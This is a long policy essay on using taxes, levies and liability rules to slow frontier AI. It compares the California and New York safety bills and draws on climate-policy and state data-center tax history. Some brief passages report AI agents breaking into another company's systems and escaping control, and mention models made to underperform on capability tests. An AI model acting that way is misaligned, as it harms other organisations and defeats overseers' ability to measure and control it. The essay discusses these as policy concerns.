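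Safety research has a small constituency, which would add very little to a campaign. The field probably employs thousands of people, while the unions that endorsed Casar's bill have millions of members. Everyone would benefit if the research prevented a disaster, but nobody would receive a check or a job offer they could credit to the tax.

Earmarking revenue for safety research might still help win over distrustful voters. Most Americans want rules for AI safety, and the carbon surveys suggest that people like a tax's revenue to go toward fixing the problem behind it. "AI companies should pay for their own inspectors" is a simple message. It would appeal less to the many voters who worry mainly about jobs and electricity bills, since retraining or rebates would address those concerns more directly. A bill's sponsor could give most of the money to households and a small share to safety.

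The companies that pay a charge could also come to support it if they got something in return. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and the companies accepted them because they wanted faster decisions on their drugs. If a law like Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act required approval for each advanced model, AI companies might pay for examiners for the same reason. Such a fee would be fairly easy to pass, but its purpose would be to get models released sooner.

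### How much a small levy would raise

In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. A 1% levy on the combined total of up to $740 billion would raise up to $7.4 billion. The real figure would be lower, because some of the spending is abroad or on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

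The levy would raise far more than the US government spends on AI safety. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Faivre and Cen. Up to $10 million of this was for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The levy would raise about 740 times that $10 million. For 2027, the institute requested $73 million, including money to expand the center, and the levy would raise about 100 times that amount.

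Private spending on safety research is harder to estimate because AI companies don't report it separately. A government that wanted to spend $1 billion a year on such research, a hundred times the center's 2026 budget, would need a levy of only about 0.14%. That would add $1.4 million to the cost of a $1 billion data center, which is too little to make any company cancel the project.

Earmarking for safety research makes a levy easier to justify but also gives legislators a reason to keep it small. Faivre and Cen advise that a tax to fund oversight should be no higher than it needs to be, whereas a tax to discourage harm should roughly match the harm. A sponsor who wants a levy high enough to slow AI has to find a much more expensive use for the money, most obviously dividends. If $7.4 billion were shared among all Americans, each would get only about $22, so people who receive the dividend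 would want a higher rate.

### When the beneficiaries need AI to keep growing

As with pollution taxes, people who receive the revenue would support higher rates only until the revenue peaked. For an AI levy, suppose that the four companies' spending before tax, now $740 billion, falls in proportion to (1 + t)^−2, where t is the tax rate. The revenue is then

revenue = t × $740 billion ÷ (1 + t)².

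| Tax rate | Spending left, before tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $725 billion | $7 billion |
| 10% | $612 billion | $61 billion |
| 50% | $329 billion | $164 billion |
| 100% | $185 billion | $185 billion |
| 200% | $82 billion | $164 billion |
| 900% | $7 billion | $67 billion |

Revenue peaks at a rate of 100%, so a group that depends on that revenue should support an increase from 10% to 100% and oppose one from 100% to 200%.

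The exponent of 2 is an assumption about how strongly companies react. If it were 3, revenue would peak at a rate of 50%. If it were 1, as when companies have fixed budgets and buy less, revenue would keep rising with the rate. For any exponent e above 1, revenue peaks at t = 1/(e − 1).

A tax rate of 100% removes three-quarters of the spending. On curves of this shape, the tax always removes more than 60% of the spending by the time revenue peaks. The beneficiaries of a small levy therefore have reason to push for a much higher one, which would help advocates of a slowdown.

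In practice, beneficiaries may stop pushing for a higher tax far earlier. Companies that can move abroad may all leave at about the same tax rate, which would make revenue collapse well before the peak in the table. Beneficiaries also care about future revenue, and a tax that slows the industry's growth leaves less to tax later. A union whose members already hold jobs paid for by a 10% levy may prefer not to risk those jobs by pushing for 50%.

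The conflict is sharpest over a pause or a ban. If a 10% levy were paying households $61 billion a year, a complete halt to the spending would end the payments. Sanders's fund would have a similar problem because its payout depends on the value of AI companies. A pause that halved the value of a $1 trillion fund would cut the annual payout from $50 billion to $25 billion. Every household that received the money would have a reason to oppose the pause, including those that supported the tax because they feared AI.

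Safety researchers might be more willing to give up the revenue, since many of them want a slowdown. But an institute with a large staff and a budget tied to AI spending would find it awkward to recommend stopping that spending.

### Diverted money

American states had trouble with both diversion and dependence after the 1998 tobacco settlement. Cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years to end lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Public-health groups hoped much of the money would go to preventing smoking, but the settlement didn't require this. Legislatures spent most of the money on other things, including closing budget gaps. In 2024, states spent only about 3% of their revenue from the settlement and tobacco taxes on prevention.

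The states also came to depend on the industry they had sued, because the payments fall when cigarette sales fall. In 2003 an Illinois judge told Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond if it wanted to appeal a judgment of about $10 billion. The company warned that posting the bond might cause it to miss its next payment to the states, and dozens of state attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond.

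A law can restrict how the money is spent more tightly than the settlement did. California's Proposition 56, a 2016 ballot measure that raised tobacco taxes, directed part of the revenue to named programs such as teaching schoolchildren about the dangers of tobacco. Faivre and Cen conclude that an AI tax would generally need similar wording for its revenue to reach the intended recipients.

Even a strictly worded earmark lets a legislature cut what it was already spending on the same purpose. If an AI levy gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $50 million a year and Congress stopped providing the $10 million the center gets now, the center would gain only $40 million. Congress could write a minimum budget into the same law, but a later Congress could repeal it, and few voters would notice.

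## Does compromise leave the brakes too weak to matter?

An AI tax can pass with its purpose intact and still do very little if legislators lower the rate or exempt the companies that objected most. Liability rules, insurance mandates and bans also have weak points. The examples in this table use invented figures.

| Measure | Ways to weaken it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Low rate, cap on payments, exemptions, expiry date, a subsidy alongside | At 10%, a company owes $1 billion on $10 billion of chips. A cap of $200 million cuts that to 2%, and further chips are tax-free |
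| Liability | Requiring proof of fault, caps on damages, safe harbors | A 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion of damage costs a developer $10 million on average. If the law caps damages at $500 million, it costs $500,000 |
| Insurance mandate | Low minimum cover, policies that exclude catastrophes | For the same risk, $100 million of cover costs about $100,000 |
| Ban, pause or cap | High size threshold, exemptions, short term | A one-year pause spares training already under way. A company that began a nine-month run the day before loses three months |

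(A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it follows set procedures.)

Subsidies are the easiest of these to overlook because they leave the tax's official rate unchanged. Suppose a state puts a 5% tax on AI chips but still exempts them from its 6% sales tax. Chips are then taxed less than office furniture. Virginia lawmakers did something similar when they passed a power tax but kept a much larger exemption.

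### California's SB 1047

The clearest record of compromise weakening AI legislation comes from three frontier AI bills in California and New York. None was a tax, but the first, California's SB 1047, combined liability, penalties and prohibitions. Its history therefore helps show whether one kind of provision survives better than another.

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote the bill in 2024. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the March 20 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and certify that conclusion under penalty of perjury.

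A developer that could not rule them out had to be able to shut the model down, and could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. The attorney general could ask a court to order a model deleted. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature that it did not support the bill but would if lawmakers made a long list of changes. Wiener accepted many of them in August. Calvin explains the amendments on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) contains the text that passed.

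| What Anthropic wanted | The bill that passed |
|---|---|
| Far fewer penalties before any harm occurs | Penalties only after harm or an imminent danger |
| No new Frontier Model Division | No division, but a new board and some duties for an existing agency |
| No mention of perjury | No mention of perjury |
| Secure storage of a dangerous model instead of deletion | No mention of deletion or shutdown as court remedies |
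| No rule that developers charge all customers uniform prices | No such rule |
| No duty on cloud companies to check who their customers are | Duty kept |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| No whistleblower duties covering contractors | Duties kept in a lighter form |

Anthropic was probably not the only company behind these changes, since Calvin credits talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. But Brookings says the most important change, no longer allowing lawsuits before harm occurs, was made at Anthropic's request and significantly reduced the bill's protection.

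Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. A state agency might enforce the wrong ones, whereas a company that would have to pay for a catastrophe has reason to find the right ones. Anthropic also said this approach should appeal to people who doubt the risks, because they could skip precautions at their own peril. Gabriel Weil defends liability on similar grounds, but he wants developers to pay even if they were careful. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would share liability only if its safety plan fell short of good practice and this contributed to the disaster.

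The August amendments moved the bill further in that direction by replacing a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. This fits the prediction that developers would try to replace strict liability with safety standards, although SB 1047 had never made liability fully strict.

The explicit ban on starting dangerous training had also disappeared by the time the bill passed. It was the provision most likely to slow frontier AI, and removing it was not among the changes Anthropic requested. Developers still had to be able to shut a model down and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk, and the attorney general could still sue for damages. The audit requirement became stricter, going from audits "as appropriate" in the March text to an independent audit every year in the final bill.

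Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 anyway. In his veto message, quoted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. The March text had covered some of those smaller models. By August the bill covered only models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, a threshold that would have weakened the law further as computing became cheaper. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, a training run that cost $100 million one year would cost about $71 million the next, and the law would no longer cover it.

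The concessions therefore did not win the governor's signature, though the bill might not have reached him without them.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill that June, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

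| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as enacted | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audits | As appropriate | Every year | No | Every year | No |
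| Damages for harm | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of development cost | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | 30% of development cost | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

The maximum first penalty for a model that used $1 billion of computing fell from $100 million in the vetoed bill to $1 million in SB 53. A company with $10 billion of annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

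SB 53 was mild from the start, and lawmakers still weakened it. It had passed the state Senate 37–0 and an Assembly committee 10–0. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then listed a dozen ways lawmakers had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

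The committee doesn't say who requested each change. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, citing the lessons of SB 1047.

In New York, most of the weakening came from the governor. Hochul's proposed rewrite struck the text of the RAISE Act and replaced it with language nearly identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's opening offer was thus a compromise that had become law in California only that autumn.

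The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, won back parts of their bill. Companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules. But the sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the use of computing spending to decide which companies the law covers. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that the revenue test used instead tends to spare Chinese developers and start-ups with plenty of investment but few sales. A new company could spend $5 billion of its investors' money on training and escape the main duties until the year after its sales passed $500 million.

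The rewritten act bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in New York until they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. Legally, this is both a cost-raising brake and a prohibition, but a company can comply by filing the statement and paying a fee that is presumably modest.

The loss of the release ban soon mattered. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS notes that no authority could have forced the company to hold it back, and that a different developer might have released it. The RAISE Act as passed would have given New York a legal basis to object to a release if it had been in force.

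Governors did much of the weakening in both states, after legislatures had accepted stronger bills. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that lawmakers elsewhere retreated to narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones as too hard on the industry. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and is an obvious target for a company's threat to leave. Supporters of a strong measure should therefore consider the governor's likely objections before they count votes in the legislature.

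Lawmakers don't always drop the demanding provisions. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to KPMG, and the bill had nearly unanimous support from both parties, according to Fortune (2026). But these audits only check whether a company is following the law and don't limit what it may train. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. It would be unlikely to do so if it expected the laws to slow it down.

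AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That may be a sensible start, but it leaves the laws without a serious charge or prohibition. The successor laws dropped SB 1047's damages and heavy penalties along with its ban on unsafe releases. In these bills, at least, measures that would make AI more expensive were no easier to defend than the ban.

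### How much time a small tax buys

A tax can be weak even if nobody amends it. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a share g each year, and that sellers pass on the whole of a tax at rate t. The tax multiplies the price of computing by 1 + t, so a fixed budget buys 1/(1 + t) as much as before. After T years of progress, the same budget buys (1 + g)^T times as much. The developer is back to what it could buy before the tax when (1 + g)^T = 1 + t, which gives

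T = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(1 + g).

A reasonable value for g is 40%, roughly the long-run trend for AI chips. A 10% tax then delays a developer by ln(1.1) ÷ ln(1.4) = 0.28 years, or 3.4 months. If g were 30%, the delay would be about 28% longer.

These figures probably overstate the delay, because developers also increase their budgets and find ways to do more with the same computing. If budgets double every year, the computing available for training grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 a year, and ln(2.8) replaces ln(1.4) in the formula. If better algorithms also double the value of each operation every year, the factor is 5.6. Both doubling rates are only illustrations.

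| Tax | Chips improve 40% a year | Budgets also double each year | Algorithms also double in efficiency each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 months | 10 days | 6 days |
| 10% | 3.4 months | 1.1 months | 20 days |
| 100% | 25 months | 8 months | 5 months |

In every case the delay happens only once.

The formula also assumes that companies can't escape the tax by training abroad, and that chipmakers don't absorb part of it. A chipmaker with a large profit margin might well cut its prices to keep sales, which would shorten the delay. A very high tax could have a larger effect than the formula predicts, because investors might give up on some projects and chipmakers might spend less on designing better chips.

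The taxes legislators have discussed are near the top of the table or off it. Even on the first column's assumptions, a 0.14% levy on data-center spending, enough to fund $1 billion of safety research a year, would delay developers by about a day and a half. Greg Casar's 3% tax on AI revenue doesn't fall directly on training, but a company that spent as much on computing as it earned and took the whole tax out of that budget would lose about a month.

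How a law defines the tax affects whether it weakens over time. A percentage tax shrinks in dollars as computing becomes cheaper, so it always raises the price by the same proportion. A fixed tax per operation grows relative to the price. If it started at 10% of the price of computing and that price kept falling at the same rate, the tax would slightly exceed the price after seven years. Such a tax could slow the pace of progress instead of causing a single delay, if Congress resisted annual requests to adjust it. Andrea Salinas's tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would shrink per operation, because each new generation of chips does more computing with the same electricity.

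### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, made a related argument in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, soon after the release of GPT-4. He was responding to Brian Slesinsky, who had proposed a small tax on each request a program sends to a language model, to discourage people from leaving models running in a loop unsupervised.

Mowshowitz replied that the price of computing was falling so fast that a tax would gain little time unless it made up most of the cost of using a model. He also thought it would tax the wrong activity, since using an existing model was fairly safe and training a much larger one was not. If every request carries the same tax, users will send fewer requests and want more from each, which gives developers a reason to train the most powerful model they can.

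His last objection was that the tax would be hard to enforce. Tax authorities would struggle to see a company's use of its own models, or a model running on a student's computer. They could do nothing about an AI system that had escaped human control, and they work far too slowly to stop one. Some countries would also refuse to collect the tax, and would attract business as a result.

Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with a model's size, computing power and data. There are few large training runs, so they are easier to find. He also suggested taxing the chips, which would help governments track them.

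The first objection holds up and agrees with the formula. The second applies less to current proposals, because Casar's tax and the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose are percentages of value, so a developer can't reduce them by packing more into each request. Mowshowitz's view that use is much safer than training is also less convincing now. The roughly 1,000 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were existing models in use, which is closer to what worried Slesinsky. But a small tax would not have stopped them, because it would have added very little to the cost of running them.

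### Weighing ease against effect

A measure that is easy to pass can still be the worse choice for someone who wants to slow AI. One way to compare measures is to multiply each one's chance of passing by the delay it would cause. With invented figures, a tax that has a 40% chance of passing and would cause a one-month delay has an expected delay of 0.4 months. A 24-month pause with a 2% chance of passing has a slightly longer expected delay, 0.48 months, even though the tax is twenty times as likely to pass.

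The result is sensitive to guesses that nobody can make with much confidence. If the pause has a 1% chance of passing instead of 2%, its value halves to 0.24 months and the tax is worth more. The calculation also assumes that the pause passes undiluted. If exemptions reduced the delay to three months in half of the cases where a pause passes, the average delay would be 13.5 months, and a 2% chance of that is worth 0.27 months.

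A 24-month halt to training may not delay AI by 24 months. Chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so the first training runs after the halt could be much larger than the last ones before it. A pause that also stopped companies from stockpiling chips would delay AI for longer, but it would be harder to pass.

By this measure, some concessions are worth making. If exempting one project reduces a pause's effect by 5% but doubles its chance of passing, its expected value nearly doubles, so Maine's refusal to exempt one data center looks like a mistake for supporters of the pause. Lowering a tax from 10% to 1% is much harder to justify. It removes about 90% of the delay, so the tax's chance of passing would have to rise almost tenfold to compensate, which is impossible if that chance was already above about 10%.

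Adding up expected months also treats every month as equally valuable. A government that needs a year to set up a testing system gets little from twelve separate chances of a one-month delay. Someone who thinks safety research benefits from any extra time would care less whether the delay comes all at once.

### What a measure can do without slowing AI

Liability can make AI safer without delaying it, so months of delay are a poor measure of its effect. A developer that faces an expected liability of $10 million, and can remove most of the danger for $2 million during training, will probably pay for the safeguards and release the model on schedule. People who want to slow AI because they fear a disaster should count that as a success, even without a delay.

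Anthropic (2024) made this case for SB 1047 in an August letter, after the amendments. It argued that the bill created "real incentives" to think about foreseeable risks early, because courts would consider a company's safety plan in deciding liability. Anthropic had asked for this provision, so its praise isn't independent, but the reasoning is sound. It depends on how much a careless company might have to pay. SB 1047 allowed for damages as well as penalties, whereas a maximum fine of $1 million is less than many safeguards cost. The RAISE Act also gives victims no right to sue, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out. The argument therefore supports the bill Newsom vetoed much more than the laws that replaced it.

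Those laws can still be useful in other ways. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, which turns voluntary promises into legal duties. A company can rewrite its plan, but it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Journalists, investors and competitors can then see which promises it has dropped.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) emphasize evidence because governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose how they manage risks and report incidents, so that later laws can be based on better information.

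Lawmakers also reduced this benefit by narrowing several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Under the text the Assembly committee analyzed, the theft of a frontier model, or a developer's loss of control over one, is reportable only if it results in death or injury. An escape like the one in July, in which agents broke into another company's systems but apparently hurt nobody, might not have to be reported. Such near misses are among the most useful evidence a legislature could have, because they reveal a danger before anyone has died from it.

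## Do weak charges lead to stronger limits or replace them?

A tax too small to slow frontier AI might still be worth passing if it made a strict limit easier to pass later. But it might also make a strict limit harder to pass, by letting legislators say they had dealt with the problem. Climate policy offers evidence for both, although the mild first steps there were seldom taxes.

### The case for starting small

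The governments that lead on climate seldom began with a carbon price. According to *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017), California and the European Union first promoted low-carbon technology and adopted carbon pricing later. The early support made the technology cheaper and created businesses with an interest in further emissions cuts.

*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), an early version of *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), explains why the order of policies might matter. It lists four barriers to a strict policy: its cost, opposition from those who would lose, a lack of capable agencies, and competition from places with looser rules. A policy can be only as strict as the worst barrier allows, so a good first step lowers that barrier without raising another.

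One of their examples is Germany, which created an environment ministry in 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, mainly to handle nuclear safety. In 1991 the ministry took charge of a law supporting renewable electricity, and its staff used the experience to design a more ambitious law in 2000. The new wind and solar companies became a lasting lobby for it. From 2003 the ministry also led Germany's work on the European carbon market, for which it had to develop the emissions data.

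Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, found that weaker climate policies consistently came before stricter ones across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. The early policies may not have caused the later ones, since growing public concern could have produced both. Luo, Peng and colleagues, in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, found that an American strategy that begins with subsidies still needs later penalties about as large as it would without them.

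The main difficulty in applying climate policy's history to AI is that the carbon charge was the late, strict step. Pahle and colleagues suggest that many governments may have to avoid significant carbon prices until other policies have built support for them. The EU chose a cap over a carbon tax largely because every member state must consent to a new EU tax. These histories support starting with a mild measure, but they don't suggest that it should be a tax.

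### What a compute tax could build

The strongest reason to start with a compute tax is that it requires measuring training runs. Suppose Congress put a 1% tax on training runs above 10^25 operations. Companies would have to report the size of each run, and tax auditors would have to learn how to check the reports. The tax would not delay anyone for long. But if Congress later banned runs above 10^27 operations, the government would already have the definitions, records and staff to enforce the limit.

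Other charges would give governments much less of the information they need to enforce stronger limits. Virginia learns from its power tax how much electricity a data center uses, but not whether the computers are training a model or storing photographs. A government could collect a tax on AI revenue using only a company's accounts. A sponsor who sees a small tax as a first step should therefore care more about what the tax measures than about its rate.

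A compute tax would do less to build a coalition. Solar companies gain when coal becomes more expensive, but few companies would gain from a cap on frontier AI. Auditors and insurers would earn fees from a growing regulated industry and would lose customers if it stopped. Makers of specialized AI, such as systems that only read medical scans, might gain if a cap spared them while restricting general-purpose rivals. They would more closely resemble the German solar companies, though many of them probably build on frontier models.

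Early concessions can also become permanent. By 2016, more than 2,100 German companies, using about a quarter of the country's electricity, paid a reduced renewable-energy surcharge or none. Pahle and colleagues think the exemptions helped the policy survive by calming its strongest opponents. They also describe a concession that governments later withdrew. Power companies at first received free permits in the European carbon market, but later had to buy them at auction.

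### Evidence that a mild measure can replace a strict one

In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a mild climate policy reduces support for a strict one. The mild policy was a nudge, a change that steers people without forcing or charging them. It signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The strict policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 a ton in the first experiment.

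In the first two rows of the table, some respondents could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The third row repeats the test with a nudge about pensions. In the last row, everyone judged both policies, but some judged the nudge first.

| Respondents | Nudge | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
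|---|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | Renewable electricity | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 adults | Renewable electricity | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 adults | Pension saving | 44% | 44% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Renewable electricity | 76% | 59% |

(Support in the second and third rows started lower because the question stressed that the tax would make heating and transport more expensive.)

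The green nudge probably had its effect by giving people hope of solving the problem cheaply. Simple reluctance to choose two policies at once doesn't explain the effect, because the pension nudge had none. The policy graduates responded to the nudges in the same way, although many had worked on public policy.

In the final experiment, asking about the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70% to 60%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Two messages removed this effect. Support for the tax was 72% when respondents first learned how little the nudge would achieve, and 73% when they instead learned that the revenue could reduce other taxes. Neither message made the nudge itself less popular.

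A similar effect may explain why an AI pause lost so much support in the AI Policy Institute's poll when the alternative was guardrails. The climate experiments are better evidence of substitution because respondents could have both policies and still turned against the tax.

This suggests that sponsors of a small AI tax should say openly how little it would do. Under the earlier assumptions, a 10% tax on computing would delay a developer by at most three or four months, and voters who know this have less reason to think the problem is solved. Sponsors will be tempted to exaggerate the tax's effect, since it is easier to win support for a bill presented as a solution than for one presented as a first step.

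The experiments are compatible with the history of climate policy because they measured opinions in a single sitting, whereas Germany's agencies and solar companies took decades to grow. A mild AI tax could reduce support for a cap this year and still make one easier to enforce in five years. Waiting is riskier for AI than for climate policy if capabilities advance quickly, because the cap may come too late.

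A weak rule can also do harm directly if it falls on the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that weak safety standards can backfire when they apply only to businesses that adapt a general-purpose AI model for a particular use. Suitable standards for both those businesses and the AI model's developer can improve both safety and performance. The analysis covers safety standards, not taxes, but it is a reason for caution about any compromise that spares developers.

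### Demanding a ban to get a tax

A demand for a ban can also make a charge look reasonable. Researchers who study protest call this a positive radical flank effect, in which an extreme group increases support for a moderate one with similar aims. The effect is negative when the extreme group discredits the moderate one as well as itself.

Climate protests provide some evidence that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. After the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London, the share of people who supported the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes experiments in which disruptive tactics reduced support for the activists who used them, but not for climate action. One of the researchers thought this might be because climate change is already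 widely seen as urgent. The public has thought about AI risk for much less time, so it may be quicker to judge the cause by its most extreme supporters.

Nobody appears to have tested whether calls to pause AI make people more willing to tax it. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons for AI campaigns from protests against genetically modified crops, notes that there is little research on AI protest groups. The arguments therefore rely on comparisons with other movements. One reader of *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* replied that Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero British emissions by 2025 had helped make a 2050 target mainstream. But a group that openly wants a pause also makes it easier for opponents to call even a small tax the first step towards one. Violence is a greater danger to the moderates. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes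 how safety groups had to disown an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated.

AI campaigners also don't divide neatly into moderates and radicals, because they disagree about which limits to impose as well as how strict those limits should be. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligent AI but opposes a domestic ban on new data centers. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls such a ban "unilateral disarmament" because other countries could keep building.

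### What happened in the states

Several states considered a harsh measure and a milder tax change at about the same time.

| State | Harsher demand | Milder tax change | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | End the sales-tax exemption for data centers | Take no new applications for three years | The milder change passed |
| Maine | Pause large new data centers | End state tax incentives for them | The governor vetoed the pause and signed the tax change |
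| New York | Pause large new data centers | Repeal the sales-tax exemption | The governor ordered a pause and promised to seek repeal |
| Ohio | Impose a moratorium, or end the exemption | Give new projects smaller tax breaks | Senate leaders pulled the bill |
| Virginia | End the exemption early | Tax electricity use | The milder change passed |

Maine is the clearest case of a prohibition and a tax change competing. Governor Janet Mills announced her veto of the pause and the loss of tax incentives on the same day, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The push for a pause may have made the loss of tax incentives seem moderate. The tax change may also have made the veto easier, because Mills could show that she had acted. Both explanations could be true, and either way the state ended up with the weaker measure.

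A tax change need not replace a pause. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order imposing a data center moratorium, she also said she would seek to repeal data centers' sales-tax exemptions, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

Virginia's data-center industry faced the threat of a larger tax bill rather than a ban. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the industry itself had proposed a tax on electricity consumption, and that lawmakers returned to the idea when repeal of the industry's tax exemption failed. The final rate was 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Virginia Lawmakers Strike Data Center Tax Deal After Budget Standoff* (2026). Lawmakers also refused the ten-year extension of the exemption beyond 2035 that the industry had wanted. The industry's proposal is good evidence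 that companies will offer a charge to avoid something worse.

The tactic can fail, as it did in Ohio. Republican legislator Gary Click presented the June bill as a compromise between industry, skeptical residents and "the absolutists seeking a moratorium", according to Signal Ohio (2026). The bill would have reduced tax breaks for new projects and left existing ones alone. The breaks cost the state and local governments about $2 billion in 2025. House Republicans wanted to end them completely, but the legislature lacked the votes to override a likely veto. Senate leaders then pulled the bill, so the demand for full repeal helped to defeat the partial cut.

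Politicians have also attacked tax breaks where no pause was close to passing. According to MultiState (2026), Governor Greg Abbott of Texas promised to work to repeal his state's exemptions but did not propose a moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* reports that more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting such exemptions. Anger about data centers probably drives both pauses and cuts to tax breaks, so the fact that they appear together is weak evidence that one helped the other.

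Illinois may provide a later test. Governor J.B. Pritzker paused tax incentives from July 1 and asked legislators for wider restrictions. Dougherty (2026), in *Data center inaction*, reports that talks on the resulting bill, the POWER Act, stalled in the autumn session and that lawmakers now hope for a deal before the new legislature takes office. If they fail, the pause on incentives may be the state's only response.

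### Raising the rate automatically

Legislators can avoid having to win a second vote by writing the stricter stage into the first law. The EU did this in its carbon market with a cap that fell by 1.74% a year, a rate it later raised to 2.2%.

An AI tax would have to rise much faster. Suppose a fixed budget buys 40% more computing each year. To hold the growth in what a developer can buy to a rate h, the tax after n years must be

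t = (1.4 ÷ (1 + h))^n − 1.

| Growth allowed | Tax after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 17% | 36% | 116% |
| None | 40% | 96% | 438% |

If developers also raise their budgets, the tax must rise even faster. A 10% tax that legislators could raise only by voting again every few years would fall behind almost at once. But a schedule that reaches 438% would alarm companies as soon as they read the bill, which would remove much of the political advantage of starting small.

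A trigger can hide some of that cost by making the increase depend on events. The rates in Greg Casar's bill rise with unemployment. For people worried about catastrophe, a more relevant trigger would be a model's measured ability to do AI research or break into computers. Skeptics could vote for such a law believing that the trigger would never be met. But companies could try to make their models underperform on the tests, and a later Congress could repeal the trigger just before it took effect.

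### Combining a cap with a tax

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, published on the EA Forum in June 2026, contains the most developed plan for combining a tax with a cap. The plan covers all the computing a company uses for research and development. A model's final training run accounts for about 10% of this, according to an estimate for one developer. Most of the rest goes to experiments that companies use to find better algorithms. A limit on training runs alone would leave those experiments unrestricted.

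The plan has four parts:

1. Small developers pay nothing. Above a threshold, the tax on each additional unit of research computing rises with the amount used.
2. No company may exceed a fixed annual total.
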